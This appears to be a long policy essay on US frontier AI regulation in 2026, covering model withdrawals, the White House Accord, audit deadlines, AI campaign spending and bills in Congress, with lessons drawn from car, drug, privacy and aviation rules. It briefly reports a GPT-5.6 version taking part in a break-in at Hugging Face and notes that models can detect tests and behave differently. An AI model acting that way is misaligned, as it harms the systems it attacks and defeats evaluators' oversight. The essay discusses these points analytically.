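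This time OpenAI agreed to a request, so Commerce did not need to use a legal power. The June order could not have compelled the company, and the voluntary framework was not due until August. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a rival's newest models off the market. On July 8, twelve days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

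### Why critics call this licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, technology policy specialist Adam Conner accepts that no single step amounted to licensing. He argues that together the steps let officials decide what standard a model has to meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. A company is not really free to refuse a request if it knows the government can withdraw its product. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described Fable's return in similar terms, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

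People with different politics reached the same conclusion. A post in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the executive order a disguised preapproval system in June. In Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute said the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor's policy.

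Under an ordinary licensing system, though, applicants know what the test is, when they will get an answer and how to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it private. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare) that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Several senators had asked for details, but in November 2026 The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still refusing to provide them.

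Keeping the hacking benchmark secret makes sense, because a company could train its model to pass a test it had seen. That doesn't justify hiding the pass mark, the timetable or the right of appeal. A developer that doesn't know what officials will object to can't tell which safety work will protect its release date, and may find it more useful to spend money on good relations with the White House. Conner also warns that officials could secretly favour a company in which the president's family had invested, or give one political party a powerful model before an election and withhold it from the other. Both examples are hypothetical, but the secrecy would make such favouritism hard to detect.

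With so little published, it is hard to say whether the government has a lasting system for holding back releases or just intervened twice in one month. OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models in November, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials had to approve them first.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government has also pressed Anthropic to accept fewer limits on how its models are used. The Pentagon effectively barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology when it designated the company a supply-chain risk in the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Conner notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

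The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk twice, under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reported that on October 13 the company asked for a rehearing. The majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

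That argument could discourage safety work. A developer needs some influence over its model to enforce limits on its use or to fix a fault after delivery. If a company can lose military business by keeping that influence, it has a reason to offer the Pentagon a model with fewer restrictions. The government may have legitimate reasons for not letting a supplier decide how it conducts military operations, but the company would still have that incentive.

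The dispute also makes the June withdrawal harder to interpret. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were less worried about Fable than eager to hurt a company they disliked. The limits on GPT-5.6 count against this explanation, because OpenAI had no such dispute with the Pentagon and still had to wait. Conner, who distrusts the administration's motives, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Published criteria would have let outsiders check whether officials treated the two companies alike.

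### The White House Accord

The administration's answer to the summer's break-ins was a voluntary agreement. On September 29, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

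1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

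The first layer covers more than the June order did, because it applies during training and is not limited to hacking. A company that followed it conscientiously might have caught a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. But the Accord sets no minimum level of safety for models and no limit on speed, so it leaves the reward for racing unchanged in Gan's model. It also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

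The signatories did not agree on what came next. According to the text, the measures might eventually become law. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### The December deadlines

The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company agreed to:

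| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

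These dates let outsiders check whether the companies are keeping what was a general promise. By New Year's Day, anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. Illinois will not require an audit until 2028, so if the companies keep to the Accord, they could have outside auditors a year earlier.

Outsiders will find it much harder to check whether the audits are any good. The companies agreed on a deadline for hiring an auditor but set none for finishing the audit. A company may also hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards to be audited against, and each company writes its own standards. The board committee could meet at the end of January without any audit results. Even that meeting is only an aim, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

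Semafor's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the Accord "nonbinding". If a company misses a deadline, Commerce could still try to withdraw one of its models. That threat may well push companies to hire auditors on time, but it is less likely to make the audits thorough, because officials have not said what a thorough audit would involve.

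### The government's own testers

The administration could make up for weak audits by testing the models itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that does this, had already worked on Fable. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, Commerce withdrew a model whose original safeguards its own experts considered extremely strong. The department may have had information that the testers lacked, but it has not explained why its decision differed from their assessment.

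In November, *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the department. The report raised concerns about the centre's independence. Staff who answer to a political office may feel pressure to clear a favoured company's model or find fault with another's. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a test result, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it while both the criteria and the results are secret.

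The centre's budget is also small. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for compulsory testing before release, puts it at $15 million and calls that too little for reliable, systematic testing. OpenAI alone plans to spend more than 3,000 times as much on computing power in 2026. Developers can also withdraw from voluntary testing at any time.

### What the government's power amounted to

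The US government showed in June that it can stop a release quickly. Anthropic switched off Fable on the day it received the letter, whereas California's attorney general took about three months between opening an investigation of OpenAI and filing a lawsuit. That speed matters a great deal when a danger spreads as soon as a model is public.

There is little evidence that releases became safer. Fable came back with better protection against one technique, but Anthropic said that technique had revealed nothing that weaker models could not do. No one has published a comparison of misuse before and after. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 for public release in July. That same month, a version of it took part in the attack on Hugging Face from inside OpenAI, so screening the model's customers could not have prevented the attack.

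Companies also cannot predict how officials will use this power or whether it will last. The June order gives no one a right they can enforce in court, and a judge could still reject the theory that using a model is an export. A new president can also cancel an executive order immediately, as Trump did with President Biden's order on AI safety on the day he took office in January 2025. Several bills in Congress would put the power to block a model into law.

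## What happened when other industries were made to be safer

Governments already keep unapproved medicines and aircraft off the market, and since the 1960s the US government has made carmakers fit safety equipment. These requirements have been in place for decades, long enough to judge whether they worked and what they cost. Data protection rules have a shorter record, but they apply to software companies.

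### Selling seat belts before the law required them

American carmakers in the early 1950s competed mainly on styling and horsepower. For the 1956 model year, Ford also tried to compete on safety. It fitted stronger door latches and a safer steering wheel to every car and offered seat belts and padding as options. Robert McNamara, the vice-president behind the campaign, warned colleagues that the government would step in if the industry did not act. Ford devoted a third of its $22 million advertising budget to safety, but dropped the theme within months after Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales.

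Many people in the car industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to The Henry Ford museum's page *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*. Ronan disagrees in *Seat Belts* (1979), a history written for the US transport department. Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6 to 28.4 percent in 1956, and demand for seat belts exceeded supply. Ford reported that one buyer in seven ordered them, although Ronan also gives a figure of 11.2 percent, or about one in nine.

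Safety therefore did not obviously reduce Ford's sales. But at least six in seven buyers went without seat belts when they had to pay extra for them. Making belts standard would have cost Ford about $25 a car, or more than $37.5 million a year, and the company was not willing to risk that.

Buyers also could not tell a good seat belt from a bad one. When Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, tested 39 brands in 1956, two-thirds failed, including some that carmakers offered. The carmakers' trade association, which General Motors dominated, had opposed an early attempt to write a common standard.

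Ronan estimates that the ten-year delay in adopting seat belts caused 200,000 deaths. The figure is surely too high, because it assumes everyone would have had belts and worn them. Millions of Americans did not wear their belts until states began requiring it in the mid-1980s.

Volvo is the usual example of a company that did better. In 1959 it made the three-point seat belt standard and let other carmakers use the design. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) argues that this helped make Volvo one of the best-known car brands, and that governments should use tax credits, public contracts and prizes to create similar rewards for safe AI. But the paper gives no sales figures to show how much the belt contributed. Rivals were also slow to follow. US law did not require belts in new cars until 1968, and three-point belts took decades to become universal. A company can gain by selling safety to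 the customers who want it most while the rest of the market changes little.

### The federal car standards and the drivers who offset them

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. The same standards applied to every company selling cars in the country.

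The economist Sam Peltzman then argued that the rules had not reduced deaths. In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls asking a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without the regulation, and the assistant could find no benefit. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) suggests this was because drivers who felt better protected took more risks. In this account, fewer people inside cars died, but more pedestrians and other people outside them did.

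Later researchers mostly found less offsetting than Peltzman had. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated his model with more detailed data and found that the rules had reduced deaths, with little or no offsetting. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but much less than the gain from better engineering. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests had found at least some offsetting, but that these tests relied on national or state totals, which cannot show how individual drivers responded to safer cars.

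The largest estimate of the benefits comes from the US road-safety agency, which also writes the rules. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) calculates that safety equipment saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. It works backwards from deaths in real crashes of modern cars, removing the effect of one piece of equipment at a time, to find how many people would have died without the equipment. The percentages are easier to follow in the forward direction. If 1,000 drivers died in a certain kind of frontal crash in cars with 1960 technology, energy-absorbing steering columns, which cut such deaths by 12.1 percent, would have reduced the number to 879. Three-point belts cut the remaining deaths by 42 percent, leaving 510.

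Kahane's total includes equipment that carmakers fitted voluntarily or before a rule required it, so it is not an estimate of what the law achieved. It also does not subtract any crashes that happened because drivers felt safer. But Kahane's results give a reason why Peltzman found so little effect. Old cars stay on the road for years, so the effect had barely begun when Peltzman looked for it. In 1975 the average car was still less than 10 percent safer than in 1955.

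By 2012, deaths of vehicle occupants per mile had fallen by 81 percent. Kahane attributes a 56 percent reduction to safer vehicles and a 57 percent reduction to everything else, including better roads, medical care and an older population of drivers. These reductions multiply, leaving 0.44 × 0.43, or 19 percent, of the original rate. If riskier driving had cancelled the whole benefit of safer cars, everything else would have had to produce the full 81 percent reduction. Crandall and Graham's conclusion therefore seems more plausible than Peltzman's. In Gan's model of AI companies, too, faster racing cancelled only part of the benefit of safety work.

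### Proof that a medicine works

Patients rely on doctors to choose their medicines, doctors do not pay for those medicines, and both get much of their information from the manufacturer. Seidman (1977) concludes in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that an unregulated market in medicines works badly. In Latin America, where rules were looser, companies made broader claims for their drugs and gave fewer warnings than they did in the United States.

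From 1938, a company had to give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market because the tests were inadequate. But companies could distribute unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision, and about 20,000 Americans had received thalidomide this way. Ten babies were born with deformities as a result.

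In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective, gave the FDA control over human trials and removed the time limit on its decisions. The original hearings had been about expensive drugs that did little good. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that the law would have passed without thalidomide, even though the law's main new requirement concerned effectiveness rather than safety.

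Drug companies had to submit much more documentation. Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a drug it marketed in 1958, 12,370 pages for one in 1962 and about 72,000 for one in 1968. Companies could not sell a new drug without complying with the rule, so economists have argued mainly about whether it was worth the cost.

After Congress tightened US drug regulation in 1962, the number of new chemical compounds introduced as drugs fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman measured how introductions before 1962 were related to the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. Projecting that relationship forward gave 41 new drugs a year, so he blamed the law for the whole shortfall of about 25.

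To measure the benefit, Peltzman asked whether doctors had been wasting money on useless new drugs. If so, demand for a drug should have fallen once they learned the truth. He compared demand soon after a drug's introduction with demand four years later and found little difference, which suggested that there had been little waste to prevent. Seidman gives the resulting yearly figures:

| Effect on consumers | Amount per year |
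|---|---|
| Less spending on ineffective drugs | $100 million gain |
| Fewer new drugs and less information about them | $300–400 million loss |
| Less competition and higher prices | $50 million loss |

The net loss is $250–350 million, which Peltzman compares to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

Peltzman's estimate depends heavily on his projection of how many drugs would have been introduced without the law. Introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. His model attributes that fall to market conditions and predicts a recovery that never came. Measured from 27, the later decline is about 11 drugs a year instead of the 25 he calculated with a model fitted to only 15 years of data. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54 percent. This suggests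 that the law probably did reduce innovation considerably, though perhaps by less than Peltzman thought.

The test for waste is weaker because, as Seidman points out, doctors seldom learn much about a drug from their own patients without a large controlled trial. They might keep prescribing a useless drug for four years, and demand for it would look as steady as demand for a good one. Peltzman also compared his results with expert ratings of the drugs and reached the same conclusion, which partly answers this objection.

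The article also leaves out safety. Peltzman tried elsewhere to weigh an occasional disaster like thalidomide against delays to important new treatments, but Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative, because no one knew how many disasters the law would prevent. Estimates for AI have the same gap, since delayed products are easier to count than catastrophes that do not happen.

Delay does cause harm, though, and regulators can reduce it. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. This is a stronger argument for faster review, when a product is urgently needed and the evidence is good, than for dropping the requirement for evidence.

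### Data protection and the apps that never appeared

Many websites and apps earn money by collecting personal data and using it to target advertising. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union passed in 2016 and began enforcing in May 2018, restricts this. Companies need a legal basis for using personal data, must let people see and delete it, and can be fined up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

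Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). The number of available apps fell by about a third between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018, and the rate of new launches fell by 47 percent. The apps that disappeared mostly had few users. The researchers worried more about apps that were never launched, because developers cannot predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Using a model of how people choose apps, the researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32 percent of the value they got from apps.

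In a reply, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google had removed many of the missing apps itself. Google announced a minimum technical standard in December 2017 and then began its first large removal of outdated apps. Its store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, well before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no similar drop.

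This seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of apps. It weakens the finding about new apps less, because their number also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up had no effect. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had decided against launching an app because of the rules. But the GDPR affected developers all over the world, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. A general slowdown in app development would look much the same, and would make the estimated 32 percent loss too high.

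Studies of investment can at least compare Europe with the United States. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), found fewer and smaller investments in young European technology companies after 2018, relative to those elsewhere. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), separated investors by location and found that EU deals led by US investors fell by about 21 percent relative to deals in the United States. Deals by EU investors fell by 13 percent, but the drop was not statistically significant. US investors also joined more deals led by European investors, which replaced some of the lost money.

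Measuring Europe's deals against America's can exaggerate Europe's loss. If each region has 100 deals and investors move 5 from Europe to America, Europe then has 95 and America has 105. Europe appears to have lost about 10 percent because it now has that many fewer deals than America, but it lost only 5 percent of its own.

*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviewed these and other studies and found that most reported harm to companies, especially smaller ones. Some also found that companies collected less personal data, but a drop in websites' use of outside data services did not last. Enforcement varied between countries, and most of the 1,279 fines published by September 2022 were for €10,000 or less. There is little evidence on how consumers were affected, which Johnson attributes largely to the difficulty of measuring what privacy is worth to them.

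Experience with the GDPR suggests that companies may change their behaviour when a law's deadline arrives and then partly return to their old habits if regulators seldom check. The GDPR is a poor guide to what frontier AI laws would cost start-ups, because it applies to a one-person app developer as well as to Google, whereas the American state laws put most of their duties on large developers.

### Aircraft, and a manufacturer that certified its own work

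Regulators must approve the design of a new airliner before it carries passengers, and independent investigators publish the causes of crashes. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. Certification cannot explain all of this 39-fold improvement, because engines, navigation and pilot training also improved, and airlines have strong reasons to avoid crashes anyway. But aviation shows that an industry can become much safer while it grows under a strict approval system.

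The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known failure of that system. In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to Airbus's A320neo, which used less fuel. Boeing decided to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, because developing a new aircraft would have taken years longer. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically based on the reading of a single sensor.

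Boeing also wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would cost airlines money. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required that training. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the officials who decided on training did not know that the company had made the software more powerful during development.

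The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Delegation makes sense because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could not hire enough people to repeat all their work. But these employees depended on Boeing for their careers, and the FAA did not fully understand how MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software, worked. After faulty sensor readings triggered the software, two aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and it did not return to service in the United States until late 2020. Congress tightened the rules on delegation that year.

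Boeing had every approval it needed, but market pressure had influenced how it sought them. The training requirement gave Boeing a reason to present an important change as minor. AI developers would have a similar reason to call a new model an update if the law required longer tests for new models.

Like the Gujarat experiment, the case shows why it matters who employs the inspector. The White House Accord leaves that choice to each developer.

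Regulators can more easily correct a failure like this in aviation than in AI. They could ground every MAX after the second crash, and investigators could trace the cause to one piece of software. An AI developer can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable within a day, but it can't recall a model that someone has stolen or that it has published for download.

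### Conditions that recur

The cases have several helpful conditions in common, though none of the industries had all of them to the same degree.

| Condition | In the other industries | In frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Strong for cars and aircraft, weaker for medicines, very weak for privacy | Partly: regulators can count break-ins and failed safeguards, but not catastrophes that have never happened |
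| Visible disaster | Thalidomide and the MAX crashes led to new laws; the GDPR passed without a comparable event | Partly: the Hugging Face attack was public, but it injured no one |
| Expert regulator | The FDA and FAA have legal powers and specialist staff | Partly: CAISSI has expert testers, but a small budget and no power to approve models |
| Rule that binds all sellers | Yes, for companies that sell in the country | Partly: state and EU laws cover large developers, but the federal government has acted against one company at a time |
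| Technology slow enough for rules to follow | Yes for cars and aircraft, less so for apps | No: developers release stronger models every few months |
| Known remedy | Seat belts, for example, existed before the law required them | Mostly no: testing and monitoring help, but no method reliably makes a model safe |

The last two conditions are the most serious gaps. By the time the US government required seat belts, engineers had shown that they worked, so the rule only had to make carmakers install them. Arbel writes that AI does not yet have an equivalent of the three-point belt. A law that required today's best safeguard might be out of date before companies finished installing that safeguard.

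Drug regulation suggests that a government can require safety without knowing how to achieve it. The FDA requires a company to prove that its drug is safe and effective, but leaves the company to work out how to make it so. The same approach could work for AI if tests predicted harm as well as clinical trials do. That is harder for AI because a model, unlike a drug, can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may behave differently, and because an attacker may later find a way to misuse the model that no tester tried.

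Carmakers could protect new buyers immediately, but older cars without the new safety features stayed on the road for years. An AI developer that finds a better safeguard can add it for all users of its online service at once. Rules for AI may therefore take effect faster than the car standards did, even though regulators have less time to write them.

Visible disasters seem to help most with passing laws, and these cases give little reason to think they improve the content of those laws. The thalidomide disaster helped pass a rule about whether drugs work, although the problem was that the drug was unsafe. The MAX disaster led Congress to fix a weakness that investigators had just exposed, but 346 people had already died. If the first AI disaster were far larger, it would be unacceptable to wait for it to find out which rule was missing.

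### The industries that are missing from the comparison

These cases are not a random sample, because economists study industries with famous laws and good data, and the regulator often creates the data. The national count of fatal crashes that Kahane used began only in 1975, after the car standards. An unregulated industry may produce no comparable figures, so its failures are harder to see.

Regulation can look more successful than it is when researchers study its successes more often than its failures. Suppose governments tried to make 20 industries safer and succeeded in 5. If researchers studied 4 of the successes and only 1 of the failures, regulation would appear to work 80 percent of the time instead of 25 percent. Governments also often act after a disaster has made a year unusually bad. The next year would probably be better even without a new rule, so people may credit the rule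 for an improvement it didn't cause.

Studies can also be biased against regulation. Researchers can measure lost apps, delayed drugs and compliance costs soon after a law takes effect, but the benefits may take decades to appear or be impossible to count. An early study may therefore make a rule look like a failure before it has had time to work, as probably happened with Peltzman's study of cars.

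Regulation was less successful with asbestos, which met most of the conditions in the table, but companies still delayed the rule for more than 30 years. The harm was measurable and widely known, the Environmental Protection Agency had studied it for ten years, and substitutes existed for many uses. The agency banned most asbestos products in 1989. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban because the agency had not shown that a less burdensome rule would be inadequate. The agency did not ban chrysotile, the last type still imported, until 2024.

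## Lobbying, campaign money and the fate of AI safety bills

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no safety requirement for frontier models, so AI companies have not needed to go to court to defeat one, as asbestos manufacturers did with a federal rule. Members of Congress had proposed many such requirements, and people in the industry had spent money and effort both on stopping these laws and on shaping them.

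### Why a company might fight a rule or ask for one

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group can defeat a much larger one that has more at stake in total. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $1 billion each and be worth $30 to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain about $10 billion, twice the companies' combined loss of $5 billion. The rule may still fail, because each company has a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will campaign for a $30 benefit that they would receive anyway if others did the work.

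George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. This argument is the main source of the idea of regulatory capture. Olson's reasoning suggests that AI companies will block rules, while Stigler's suggests that they will obtain rules that suit them.

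A company may also want a rule because it would like to be more careful but cannot afford to do so alone. These motives should lead companies to support different bills:

| Motive | Bills the company should support | Bills it should oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the cost of safety | Voluntary ones, or none | Any with serious penalties |
| Bind rivals as well as itself | Strict limits on every frontier developer | Rules that leave out a close rival |
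| Keep out smaller companies | Costly duties that also apply to small developers | Rules that exempt small developers |
| Escape state laws | Federal rules that replace stricter state ones | Federal rules that leave state laws in force |

Federal lobbying reports are little help in telling these motives apart, because companies must disclose how much they spent and which bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took. Campaign spending is more revealing because it supports or opposes particular candidates.

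### Two networks with opposite aims

A super PAC is a campaign committee that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs took opposite sides on AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

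Public First wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections. Money from the other network, Leading the Future, is harder to trace. The network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

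AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about ten hours. By the rough estimate given earlier, a month's delay would cost Anthropic $2.8 billion in revenue, or $280 million in profit at a 10% profit margin. Spending $79 million to stop a law that caused such a delay would be worthwhile if it cut the law's chance of passing by 28 percentage points, or by 3 points if the company counted all the lost revenue. Companies that expected strict rules could therefore afford to spend far more on elections than they did.

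The largest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was a candidate. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. A later count in Stan is slightly higher, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him.

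Supporters of regulation spent almost twice as much as opponents in this race because people connected with a frontier developer paid for part of their campaign. Olson's theory would predict the opposite, with well-funded opponents and poorly funded supporters. Bores still lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a vote against regulation. Other legislators may have learned from the race that writing an AI law can attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

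### How the candidates fared in November

The networks spent much less on the general election. By late October only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, lists the competitive races and their results. These are the main ones that attracted AI money:

| Race | AI money | Result |
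|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
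| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |

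The South Carolina figure comes from Stan; White puts it at nearly $4.1 million. White found that the candidates favoured by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. The spending total is weak evidence about AI, because it includes more than $64 million that cryptocurrency groups spent on one Senate race in Ohio.

The table is a poor test of whether AI money helps or hurts a candidate. Most of the candidates it supported were Republicans, and Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Many of these Republicans would probably have lost anyway.

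A network's overall win rate is no better evidence, because both the AI and the crypto groups also gave money to candidates who were almost certain to win. If a group spends $100,000 on each of 20 safe seats and $4 million on one close race that it loses, it has backed the winner in 95 percent of its races but spent two-thirds of its money on a loser. The money spent on safe seats may still be a good investment, because the group wants friends in Congress and a member who didn't need the money can still be grateful for it.

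Voters were angrier about data centres than about any safety bill. On the same day, they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Olson's theory helps explain this, since a data centre burdens the people who live near it, giving them good reason to organise, while the risk of an AI catastrophe is spread over everyone. A member of Congress who promises to be tough on AI companies could satisfy many of these voters without supporting any rules on frontier models.

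### From the June draft to the September standstill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a federal AI law that would pre-empt state ones. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed and, according to LawAI, wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her. On June 4, 2026, they published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

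One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Some companies and members of Congress also opposed it, and many observers thought it unlikely to pass, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

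On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which placed more duties on larger developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes the first two levels of duties. Any developer that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish reports about it and report incidents. A developer that also had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would need a safety framework, a yearly independent audit and federal registration. The bill would also give the government an emergency power that the state laws lack.

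Senators were meanwhile negotiating a bill of their own. The three leading the talks were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises the terms that Reuters obtained:

- Developers would have a duty of care, meaning that they must design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes.
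- The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- Federal law would override state AI laws.

The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks and opposed pre-empting state laws with a weak federal standard.

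Republican leaders were also unsure that Congress should act at all. House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Members of Congress who wanted a law therefore had to persuade colleagues to spend time on a bill the president might veto.

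Some members tried narrower bills:

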